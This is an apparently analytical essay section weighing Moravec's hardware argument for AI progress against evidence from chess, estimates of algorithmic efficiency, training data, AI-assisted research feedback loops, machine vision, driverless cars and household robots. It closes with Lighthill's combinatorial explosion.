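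Chess was the most visible exception to the stall, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special machines. On Moravec's chart, chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2,700 in 1997. He credited the rise especially to a ten-millionfold increase in the move sequences a machine could explore, but also to stored openings and endings, careful tuning, and a handful of good ideas that programmers had selected by trial and error.

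Chess programs kept improving as they got more computing power, as the hardware thesis predicts. But chess programmers already had a method that could use any amount of speed, and McCarthy complained that most other problems lacked one. The stall at 1 MIPS removes some evidence against Moravec, but it doesn't show that faster machines would have helped with other problems.

### Bloated software, the complexity brake and the bitter lesson

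In *One Half a Manifesto* (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software does not improve the way chips do. As processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, he wrote, programs grow slower and more bloated until they use up the available speed and memory. Large programs also remained brittle, and people had not become much better at writing them. Even with a computer a million times faster, someone would still have to write the intelligent program.

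Lanier's description fits much office software, but AI developers no longer write most of the program by hand. The code for a small language model and its training can fit into about 600 lines, and training sets millions or billions of numbers that no programmer chooses. His complaint about brittleness has held up better, since current models still often fail at tasks they complete on other attempts.

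In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves disputed Kurzweil's forecast of a "singularity" in 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence and transform society. They thought software this capable would require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that work, because scientists need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theory as they study a natural system more deeply. They wrote that people would still be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near.

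Kurzweil replied that software does improve exponentially, and cited a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers. The report described a planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, making it 43 million times faster to solve. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. He also argued that the brain's design cannot be unmanageably complex, because the genome that specifies it compresses to about 50 million bytes.

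AI has not followed the route Allen and Greaves predicted, though their date remains open until 2100. Developers built language models that converse and write programs without first explaining human thought, and neuroscientists still cannot fully explain a worm with 302 neurons. Kurzweil's genome argument looks better than it did, since a short training program, given a lot of data, also produces something far more complicated than itself. But evolution found the genome through an immense search, and knowing the genome's length doesn't tell anyone how to write an equivalent program. Kurzweil's planning example came from a field that people noticed because it had improved so much.

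Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known modern version of the hardware argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computing had beaten, by a large margin, methods that build in researchers' knowledge of a subject. He gave the falling cost of computing as the ultimate reason. Built-in knowledge, he wrote, helps at first and pleases the researcher, but progress then levels off, and the breakthrough comes from large-scale search or learning. His examples were chess, Go, speech and vision.

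GPT-3, released the following year, supported Sutton's view. It used largely the same design as GPT-2 with more than 100 times as many parameters, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. Sutton has since doubted whether language models are a good example of his lesson, because they learn from what people wrote rather than from their own experience. His lesson also supports the third premise more than the fourth. It suggests which kind of method to pursue, but researchers still have to find a general method that can use the extra computing, and the price of chips doesn't determine when they will.

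### Measuring better methods

The cleanest way to separate methods from hardware is to run old and new programs on the same machine. The test in which a modern chess program reaches Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop processor does this, but it doesn't count the computing used to find the program's methods. Programmers of modern chess engines test their changes over enormous numbers of games, so a 1994 computer would have been of little use for developing the program, even though it could have run the finished version.

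In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked for similar evidence in game playing, logical satisfiability problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, perhaps half of it due to hardware. Computing accounted for a larger share in Thompson and colleagues' regression, but the regression could not separate the effect of computing from that of algorithms. Grace's data were noisy, and she warned that some examples had drawn attention because their progress was unusually fast. The improvements mostly came in small steps that formed fairly smooth curves over several years, which supports the idea that algorithms, like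 hardware, improve along a trend.

Researchers usually measure software progress in AI models by how quickly the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls. A method that needs a third as much compute triples a developer's effective compute. If the developer also uses four times as much training compute, effective compute rises twelvefold.

Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI produced the most widely used estimate of how fast language-model methods improve in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). They collected results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the date. They attributed to better methods any improvement that model size and the amount of training text did not explain. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, which is roughly a threefold drop each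 year. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of about 22,000.

The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. But developers with the largest budgets may also have better methods, in which case the statistics cannot separate the effects of budgets and methods on the models' improvement. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) mentions a critique by Parker Whitfill that the growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". With updated data, the confidence interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

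Another approach uses prices. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a study that divided the fall in the price of openly available models by the fall in hardware prices. The study used these models to limit the effect of competition on prices. The result suggests that methods became about three times as efficient each year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the short life of most AI tests, which models soon master. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of capability. A model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases. They then related capability to training compute:

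capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more computing and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since models of one generation share the same training methods, and got an average of 0.168. They then used this value to subtract the effect of computing from every leading model and found that b rose by about 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given level of performance therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

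Small changes in k change that result a lot. Two of the Llama generations give savings of fourfold to fivefold a year, but the third gives twentyfold, and the full range is from no gain to fiftyfold. Ho and colleagues don't know why the third generation differs. By their central estimates, better methods alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year, while the leading models gained 0.55. Methods therefore account for roughly half the progress, which is close to what Grace found in older fields.

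MIRI's estimate of 16- to 60-fold a year comes from fitting a line, for each level of ability, through each new model that reached it with less compute than any before. The median slope of these lines is 16-fold, and a weighted average is 60-fold. The author expects 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. The method relies on few models and can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched it with roughly a fifth of the training compute, which Epoch AI points out is equivalent to a gain of 5¹², or over 200 million times, a year.

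MIRI also measures how much computing it takes to match what an existing model can do. Developers can reduce this amount through distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the computing that had gone into the original. Distillation very quickly reduces the computing needed to reproduce known abilities, but it can't take a developer past the best existing model, so catch-up rates are a poor guide to when machines will solve problems that no machine has solved.

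### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the individual inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models with and without improvements adopted since 2017, and measured how much extra compute the models needed without each one. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Multiplying the separate gains gave 21.7-fold, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold gain. With published estimates for improvements they didn't test, the total was still less than 100-fold.

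Most of the missing gain seems to come from inventions that help more as models grow. Before 2017, leading language models typically used a design called the LSTM, which reads text one word at a time. The Transformer, introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage at once. Suppose the loss above its floor falls as C^(−p) for the old design and as C^(−q) for the new one, where C is training compute and q is larger than p. The old design then needs more compute to match the new one by a factor proportional to

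C^(q/p − 1)

If q is 1.3 times p, the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in C. Someone who compared the two designs every year, using larger models each time, would record steady "algorithmic progress" even if nobody had come up with a new idea since 2017.

In the experiments, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. Gundlach and colleagues extended the curves to the largest scale they considered and estimate a total gain of 3,360 times between 2012 and 2023, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain comes from two changes, the Transformer and Hoffmann's way of dividing compute between model size and text, which replaced Kaplan and colleagues'. For a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the decade's gain might be 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law gives in ten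 years.

| Estimate | How it separates methods from hardware | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* | statistical model with a term for the date | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Ho and colleagues | subtracts the effect of compute within model families | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| MIRI | least compute needed to match existing models | 16× to 60× | 2× to 200× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | experiments on small models, extended to large ones | 2.1× | – |
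| Epoch AI's best guess, including later training stages | judgement based on many estimates | 10× | 2× to 50× |

Gundlach and colleagues ran small experiments, with a largest model of 29 million parameters, and their estimate for 2023 extrapolates several orders of magnitude beyond their data. They may also have underestimated the LSTM, because researchers have spent years tuning Transformers but have done little tuning of large LSTMs. They found, however, that the two big changes still account for most of the gain if the difference between the exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured.

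If the result holds, effective compute overstates how independent methods are from machines. It multiplies the gain from chips by the gain from better methods, which makes sense only if those methods would have saved as much on smaller computers. Gundlach and colleagues show that the measured gain also depends heavily on the baseline. Across a series of ever larger modern models, efficiency grows 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the same models have a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary Transformer.

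Programs kept up with machines after 2017, partly because one good design continued to improve as developers gave it more computing. A slowdown in computing would therefore also slow the measured progress of methods. A forecaster who predicts a date by extending the trends in computing and methods separately would miss this effect.

### Data as a third input

Better data also reduces the computing a model needs, and most estimates of algorithmic progress count this as an improvement in method. Epoch AI compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model should use computing a million times as efficiently, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho explains much of this with the researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data. Early models learned from raw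 web pages. Developers now filter the text heavily, choose the mix carefully and add material written by other models for the tasks they want a model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and Surge AI, one supplier, had revenue of over $1 billion.

The evidence on how much data quality matters is mixed. In a large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the best new collection of web text gave a tenfold gain in efficiency, but most older collections were within a factor of three of one another. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test data themselves, but better data might explain part of the factor of about 6.5 that their curves leave unexplained. Data also explains improvements in 2025 more easily than scale does, because training compute did not grow much that year.

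The price of chips does not determine the supply of good data, since much of it comes from people who wrote for other reasons or from specialists whom developers pay. A hardware forecast made in 1976 or 1998 could not have included the text on the internet. But some apparent gains from data come from computing done elsewhere. For example, when a large model writes the training text for a small one, researchers usually count only the small model's compute.

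### Research that uses computing, and AI that does research

A new method must work at the scale where developers will use it, and testing whether it does takes computing power. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also need the most compute to find and confirm. Ideas often succeed in a small model and fail in a large one. Others fail in a small model and succeed in a large one. For example, training a model to reason at length made later models much better but would probably not have helped GPT-2. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs and the rest went into experiments.

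Some programs can be improved with little more than patient work. In a public contest to train a small language model quickly, participants made training 33 times as fast through 82 successive improvements, according to The Decoder, an average gain of about 4% each. METR estimated that each 1% of extra speed took 16 hours of work, most of it spent on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold gain took roughly 5,600 hours, or three working years for one person.

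AI systems now do part of this work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how engineers went from pasting short snippets out of a chatbot to using agents that write and edit whole files. Lines of code merged per engineer per day at the company rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August, according to a company chart that Willison (2026) reproduces. These figures show heavy use, but they don't measure how much faster the research goes. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* uses a more demanding measure. It finds that contributors to OpenAI's Codex merged code requiring very high effort on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

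If better AI speeds up research and the research makes better AI, progress might continue without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong the loop has to be:

r × e × s > 1

The first factor, r, is the long-run percentage rise in the efficiency of methods for each 1% of extra research effort. The second, e, is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point of AI capability, measured on an Epoch AI index built by the Rosetta Stone method. The third, s, is the number of points gained when efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.7. If the product of the three exceeds one, each round of improvement makes the next one faster even when computing and staff stay fixed. If it is less than one, improvement under those conditions gradually slows.

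Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because research effort and the efficiency of methods have both grown about threefold a year. That looks like a mild version of Allen's brake, since exponential growth in efficiency has taken exponential growth in research. With s at about 6.5, the loop sustains itself if one more point of capability raises research effort by at least 15%. The best available estimate of that increase, e, is about 9%. It comes from an Anthropic survey in which staff said AI had made them four times as productive, and it spreads that gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely too high. A doubling, the top of the range in METR's own survey of technical workers, would make e about 4%.

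At 9%, the product is about 0.56. By the same formula, a loop of that strength more than doubles the effect of adding chips or people, but the loop still depends on someone adding them.

However, the conclusion depends on the estimate of algorithmic progress. With Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold a year instead of threefold, r becomes about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Ho accepts that faster progress in methods makes a runaway loop more plausible. But he thinks researchers get too much credit for gains that came partly from scaling up a few old inventions, and he is inclined to expect computing to limit the loop. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

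The loop could also weaken as it runs. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples and leave the rest to people. If half of a training run's computing goes to a process that AI can't improve, AI can at most double the run's efficiency. Phil Trammell adds, in a report for Epoch AI, that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide up their work and combine the results. AI may also improve much more at tasks that a computer can check, such as speeding up code, than at the broader abilities that the hard problems require.

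A shortage of training compute might stop the loop altogether if new methods work only on larger models. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better methods help up to the limit of what the available computing power can exploit, after which further ideas achieve nothing until there are more chips. They also give a reason to doubt this. Researchers may have found methods that suit large scale because computing power kept growing, which made those methods more useful. If it stopped growing, researchers or their AI systems could look for methods that get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

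METR found that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled. A feedback loop with a strength of 0.5 would produce roughly that increase, but it could also be the start of a stronger loop. Distinguishing the two would require holding computing power and staff constant to see whether progress keeps accelerating, and no leading developer has tried that.

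## Seeing, hearing and handling objects

Moravec thought his argument was strongest for the senses. In *ripples and puddles*, he allowed that existing hardware might seem good enough for reasoning, with only ideas missing, but he called this view "preposterous for sensing". Ears and eyes take in megabytes of raw data every second, and a program has to test thousands or millions of hypotheses against that data. If faster chips solve any of AI's hard problems within a generation, they should solve the problems of sensing.

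### Moravec's paradox

In the early 1970s, researchers at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to computers that could already prove theorems and solve calculus problems. Moravec (1991) recalls in *The Universal Robot* that the result was a shock. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon University had two desk-sized computers that played grandmaster chess if someone typed in the moves, but a robot that could find and move the pieces was still complicated and unreliable. People now use the term Moravec's paradox for the observation that what is easy for humans tends to be hard for machines, and often the reverse.

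Moravec explained this through evolution. For hundreds of millions of years, our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving, so large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. We don't notice the skill because everyone has it. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and we are not very good at it, but until recently we had no competition. He thought an average computer in 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement. For arithmetic, he compared a computer that had calculated pi to a billion decimal places with William Shanks, who spent several years calculating 707 places by hand and got everything after the 527th wrong.

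An old skill may depend on fast computation and also on a great deal of knowledge, built in by evolution, about how objects look and behave. In a reply to critics published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the writer, apparently Moravec, argues that most human intuition is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Faster chips provide the operations, but the knowledge must come from another source.

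### What each level of computing allowed

In 1998, Moravec used thirty years of computer vision to list what robots could do at each level of computing power.

| Computing | What a program could do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | track a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background | early vision research |
| 10 MIPS | follow complex patches of grey | smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
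| 100 MIPS | follow less predictable features, such as roads | Carnegie Mellon's Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 MIPS | sense the rough three-dimensional layout of a place | stereo-vision programs, including his own |
| 10,000 MIPS | find three-dimensional objects in clutter | programs that pick parts out of a bin |

Researchers had run the bin-picking programs at only 10 MIPS for about an hour. That is 36 billion instructions, which a 10,000 MIPS computer would execute in 3.6 seconds. This is the kind of slow demonstration McCarthy had asked for in 1976, and it makes Moravec's case convincing for this task. But his evidence went no further, because longer experiments would have needed more memory and patience than researchers had. His estimate for the whole brain was another four orders of magnitude above the bin-picking programs.

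The list also describes programs people had written, so it cannot be used to separate the effects of speed and better programming. *Natural Language Processing* (1996) reports an earlier version that put grandmaster chess at 10,000 MIPS. Two years later, Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS. The number depends on the program chosen and how well it has to perform.

More computing power also changed how people developed the programs. At 1 MIPS, the best results came from highly efficient code that experts wrote by hand. At 100 MIPS, programs had so many adjustable settings that automatic learning from examples worked better than having "overburdened programmers" choose them.

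### Reading and speech

Text recognition followed this pattern. Good programs for reading print appeared at the end of the 1980s, when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS. They relied on detectors that programmers had designed for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs began learning unusual typefaces from examples, and the best soon learned everything that way.

Speech took more computing and much more data. In 1992, Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated Sphinx II, which could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuitry. According to Moravec, the group trained it on hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Its statistical method was already about twenty years old, so most of the advance came from faster machines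 and the recordings, and the new ideas were mainly about how to use both.

Neural networks replaced those statistical tables in the 2010s. In 2022, OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recogniser trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, roughly a thousand times as much as Sphinx II had. Machines have caught up with people on standard tests of reading printed text. In *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026) tested six leading general-purpose AI systems on reading text in images. The systems scored between 93.8 and 98.1, compared with 98.0 for people.

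These two tasks are the hardware argument's best cases, because useful programs arrived within a few years of cheap machines that could run them, as the fourth premise requires. But both tasks had an advantage that most physical skills lack, because people constantly produce text and recorded speech for their own purposes, and a transcript gives the program the right answer to learn from.

### Image recognition

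Until 2012, most programs that recognised objects in photographs used hand-designed features. Researchers decided which patterns of edges and corners mattered, wrote code to find them, and used a fairly simple learning program to sort the images. That year, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a neural network, later known as AlexNet, in the annual contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories, with five guesses per image. AlexNet was wrong about 15% of the time, and the next-best entry was wrong 26% of the time.

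AlexNet's basic design was old. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) traces it to Kunihiko Fukushima's 1979 network, which could recognise a shape anywhere in an image, and to a training method that several people had worked out by about 1982. AlexNet added some useful techniques for training larger networks. It was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, which would have been hard to collect before the internet, using two graphics cards made for computer games.

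Training AlexNet took the cards five or six days and about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. A personal computer from 1997 would have needed about 160 years, so anyone who had thought of AlexNet in the 1980s could not have tested it. In 1991, Moravec listed neural networks among the "well publicized fads" that gave simple demonstrations and then got stuck on real problems. He was right about how they performed at the time. They later made progress on real problems partly because hardware got faster, so his general argument was more accurate than his judgement of neural networks.

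Later systems used much more computing and data. *GATE* cites ViT-Huge/14, a network that correctly names about 89% of ImageNet pictures with a single guess, compared with about 60% for AlexNet. Training it took 4 × 10²¹ operations, about 8,000 times as many as AlexNet, and some 300 million images. Methods also improved, and *GATE* quotes an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in computer vision falls by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

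The same paper estimates how little computing might be enough. By a rough mathematical argument, a network needs at least 40,000 adjustable numbers to sort images into 1,000 categories. Training it on 1,000 images of 400 patches each would take about 10¹¹ operations, which a 1-MIPS computer could do in 28 hours. If that were right, McCarthy would be correct that good enough ideas could have produced vision in the 1970s, even counting the computing needed for training. *GATE* calls the figure "highly speculative", and nobody has trained such a network with anywhere near so little computing.

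The timing of the breakthrough is weaker support for Moravec than it may seem. If computing power doubled every two years, a millionfold shortage in 1976 would have closed in about 2016, close to when image recognition took off. But Moravec forecast that it would take a decade, until 1986. He also thought vision alone needed only a tenth as much computing, and at the two-year rate a shortage of that size would have closed by about 2009.

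AlexNet ran on two graphics cards, which cost about $500 each and could together perform around 3 trillion operations a second. That is about 30 times what Moravec estimated human vision requires, so by that measure a researcher's desktop computer was fast enough by 2012. But AlexNet sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, which is only a small part of what people do with their eyes, and the rest has taken much longer.

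### Machine vision in late 2026

Rasheed and colleagues compared the six systems with people and with specialist programs on 55 tests. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model, did best on most of them. The table gives its scores on some of the tests that people had also taken.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems with pictures | 92.5 | 78.7 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 95.8 |
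| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 94.1 |
| Understanding driving scenes | 80.8 | 88.1 |
| Counting objects | 82.7 | 94.0 |
| Finding a described object in a 3D scene | 73.8 | 95.0 |
| Visual recognition | 77.0 | 98.9 |

Moravec's paradox fits most of this table: the model is furthest ahead in mathematics and furthest behind in plain recognition. One exception is that the model scored only 23.8 against 82.0 on microscopy and pathology images, which people need years of training to read. Specialist programs also remain much better at reconstructing exact shapes, with the best general system making an error 2.3 times as large. These programs are usually far smaller, so a lack of computing power can't fully explain the general system's larger error.

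*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) looked for questions that ordinary people find easy and models find hard, and kept a question only if three people independently got it right. GPT-6 Astra answered 65.6% of the 2,876 questions correctly in at least one of three tries. No model got more than 27.5% of the counting questions right. These scores look far worse than those in the table because the researchers removed questions that models could already answer. They show that large gaps remain, but they don't measure how often a model would fail in everyday use.

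Two earlier tests compared models with children. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) gave models 388 puzzles that need little language, such as following a line through a tangle or finding the odd shape out. The best model scored 49.7% and adults 94.1%. In a smaller trial, the model was about 20% behind six-year-olds. No model scored above 20.5% on counting stacked blocks, while people got every answer right, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily*. Newer models have done better. *KidVis* (2026) compared 20 models with six- and seven-year-olds and found that larger models did not see proportionally better, which counts against the third premise for this kind of task.

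An experiment in *ResVision* (2026) helps explain why. A model of this kind cuts an image into small patches and turns each into a token, much as it does with pieces of text. The researchers drew between 6 and 20 objects across a strip ten tokens wide and asked one model to count them. It was right at least 93% of the time when there was fewer than one object per token, 27% of the time when there was exactly one, and never when there were more. Yet a simple statistical classifier trained on the same tokens recovered every count, so the information had reached the model but it could not use it.

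Enlarging the picture spreads the objects over more tokens. Doubling an image's width and height requires four times as many tokens, and so more computing power. Better methods can use those tokens more carefully. *ResVision* raised four models' average scores on 29 tests by 3.4 to 4.9 points, without retraining them, by enlarging only detailed images and showing the whole picture beside every close-up. Faster chips would help machine vision, but models also have to learn to use the visual information they already receive.

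### Driverless cars

In 1995, one of the Navlab vehicles steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while people worked the brake and accelerator. It had about 100 MIPS of computing power. It took another 25 years to automate the rest of the driving well enough for Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, to open a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in 2020.

The last part was so slow because driving demands extreme reliability. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles will seem flawless in a demonstration but be far too dangerous to sell. Engineers had to prepare for rare events that few recordings include, such as a flooded street or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. They used not only faster computers but also better sensors, detailed maps,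 neural networks and millions of miles of practice.

By the start of 2026, Brooks considered Waymo the clear leader in the United States, with Amazon's Zoox a very distant second. General Motors' Cruise had been the first to run a regular service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. Cruise suspended operations in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and General Motors closed it the next year.

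Waymo's cars have no driver, but they still depend on people. When a car's software can't tell how to proceed, it can send images to a control centre and request guidance. The company also pays gig workers about $20 to go out and fix small problems, such as a door that a passenger left open. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with unlit signals that day, but they requested confirmation so often that the staff could not keep up, and stationary cars blocked junctions until the company paused the service.

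Waymo said it had programmed these checks as a precaution in its early days and would now let cars decide for themselves more often. The number of requests therefore overstates the cars' limitations. It is also hard to know how much the cars rely on staff in normal conditions, and Brooks complains that companies do not disclose the human work behind services that look fully automatic. He expects the rate of human intervention to determine whether the business makes money.

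Computing power is no longer an obvious obstacle. One Nvidia chip for cars performs 254 trillion 8-bit operations a second, more than the 100 trillion instructions a second that Moravec estimated would match an entire human brain. The two kinds of operation are only loosely comparable, but driving uses a small part of what a brain can do. By Moravec's estimate, cars should have had more than enough computing power for years.

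### Robot hands and household robots

Moravec expected the first "universal robots" between 2000 and 2010. He said they would need a billion operations a second (1,000 MIPS), about a thousand times what robots had in 1991, to get around, find objects and control their arms. This first generation would clean bathrooms, weed lawns and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients, once someone had written the software for each job. Later models would learn and eventually reason.

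The predicted computing power arrived on time. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec reported that the computing power of research robots had risen from about 1 MIPS to 1,000 in roughly a decade from 1990. Some abilities came with it, as robots mapped unfamiliar offices and vision systems followed moving faces. The hardware argument's clearest failure in predicting physical tasks is the robot that cooks and cleans, which has not appeared even though a phone now has many times the computing power Moravec said it would need.

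Brooks reports that humanoid robots had done no practical work that he could find by the start of 2026. Company videos mostly showed a slow pinching grip, and none showed a robot finding things by touch or handling several small objects in one hand, as people often do. Robots seemed to handle objects on their own in the videos, but people controlled them remotely at live demonstrations. Companies planning to put robots in homes also intended to use remote operators. The robots ran for minutes on a battery, could not recharge themselves and needed help after a fall.

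Brooks has a stake in this debate, because he has published sceptical predictions about robots since 2018 and scores them every year. But he has also built humanoid robots since 1992, and a company he founded sold thousands of robots with humanlike arms to factories. Some manufacturers agree with him. He quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics said the company was still trying to make a humanoid that "does useful work". Battery life could improve within a few years. Skilled hands look harder, because nobody has shown even a slow version that works as well as a person's.

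Understanding a household scene is now much easier for machines than acting in it. In tests by Rasheed and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra scored 82.3 on questions about physical settings, ahead of the previous best model. It completed 78% of its navigation tasks, which is impressive for a general-purpose system, but a 22% failure rate would frustrate someone using it at home.

### Why robots lag behind

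Part of the reason is a lack of data. Language models learned from text that people had already put online, and AlexNet from their photographs. Nobody has a similar record of the forces and finger movements that people use to button a shirt. Robots can collect their own data, but only in real time, and often with a person guiding every movement. One of the largest shared collections, Open X-Embodiment, has about a million recorded movements from 22 types of robot, while language models train on trillions of words.

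Faster chips could let simulation replace some of this practice. In 1991 Moravec proposed a robot that would rehearse making beef Stroganoff many times in a simulated kitchen, learning each time it knocked its elbow. Engineers now train walking robots this way, running thousands of simulated copies at once. The method works less well for hands, because cloth, wet dishes and soft food are hard to simulate accurately. Moravec expected building good simulators to require "a large community of patient researchers".

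Touch is another problem. The skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and people rely on them to notice when a glass starts to slip. Most robot hands have few sensors or none, and video of people working does not record what they feel. Brooks argues that companies are collecting the wrong data and teaching robots the wrong thing. If he is right, training larger models on more video will not give robots skilled hands. The robots would first need better sensors, and then data from them.

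Many household tasks also require a long sequence of steps, each of which must succeed. A robot that has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step and cannot correct its mistakes finishes a 20-step task 82% of the time and a 100-step task 37% of the time. More computing can help the robot notice and correct mistakes, but some, such as breaking a plate, cannot be undone.

Some of the difficulties are mechanical. A walking robot that loses power may fall on someone, so the emergency stop button that factory robots have could be dangerous. Lighter robots are safer, but they cannot carry much or help an elderly person out of bed. Moravec was already worrying about the weight of batteries and motors in 1991, and both have improved much more slowly than chips.

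Faster chips would help most directly with computing on board the robot. A robot hand needs to correct its grip many times a second, and a distant datacentre may respond too slowly or lose the connection. Suppose a robot's model has 100 billion adjustable numbers, stored in one byte each, and uses all of them ten times a second. The robot's memory must deliver a terabyte every second, several times what today's robot computers can manage. Memory speed has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed, so this limit may last longer than expected from chip speeds alone. Smaller models avoid the limit but usually store less knowledge.

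Some economists treat computing as the main obstacle. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that people will keep physical jobs for a long time because automating them takes several orders of magnitude more computing than automating mental work. If computing were limited, people might keep those jobs for good. But the paper puts the world's AI computing at about 10²² operations a second in 2025, enough for ten million brains by Carlsmith's central estimate. A laboratory can connect a single robot by cable to a nearby datacentre and give it far more computing than it could carry. Nobody has shown a robot with human dexterity even under those conditions, so making chips small and cheap enough to put inside a robot would not be enough to give it that dexterity.

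## Reasoning, common sense and unfamiliar problems

Moravec conceded that a lack of ideas might seem to be all that holds back machine reasoning, and critics expected faster chips to help least in this area. James Lighthill argued that the possibilities in a real problem multiply faster than any computer can check them. Hubert Dreyfus argued that people understand the world through know-how that nobody can write down as rules.

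### Lighthill's combinatorial explosion

Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, for an outsider's view of AI. It published his survey, with comments from researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill had spent two months on the subject. John McCarthy remarked in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many researchers but cited no specific papers.

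Lighthill blamed much of the field's disappointment on "the combinatorial explosion". A program that reasons has to combine pieces of knowledge, and the number of combinations grows far faster than the number of pieces. Suppose a program plans by trying every order of the steps. Ten steps have about 3.6 million orders, which a computer can check quickly. Twenty steps have 670 billion times as many. If price-performance doubles every two years, chips need almost 80 years to improve that much. In theorem proving, Lighthill wrote, researchers had found the explosion "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

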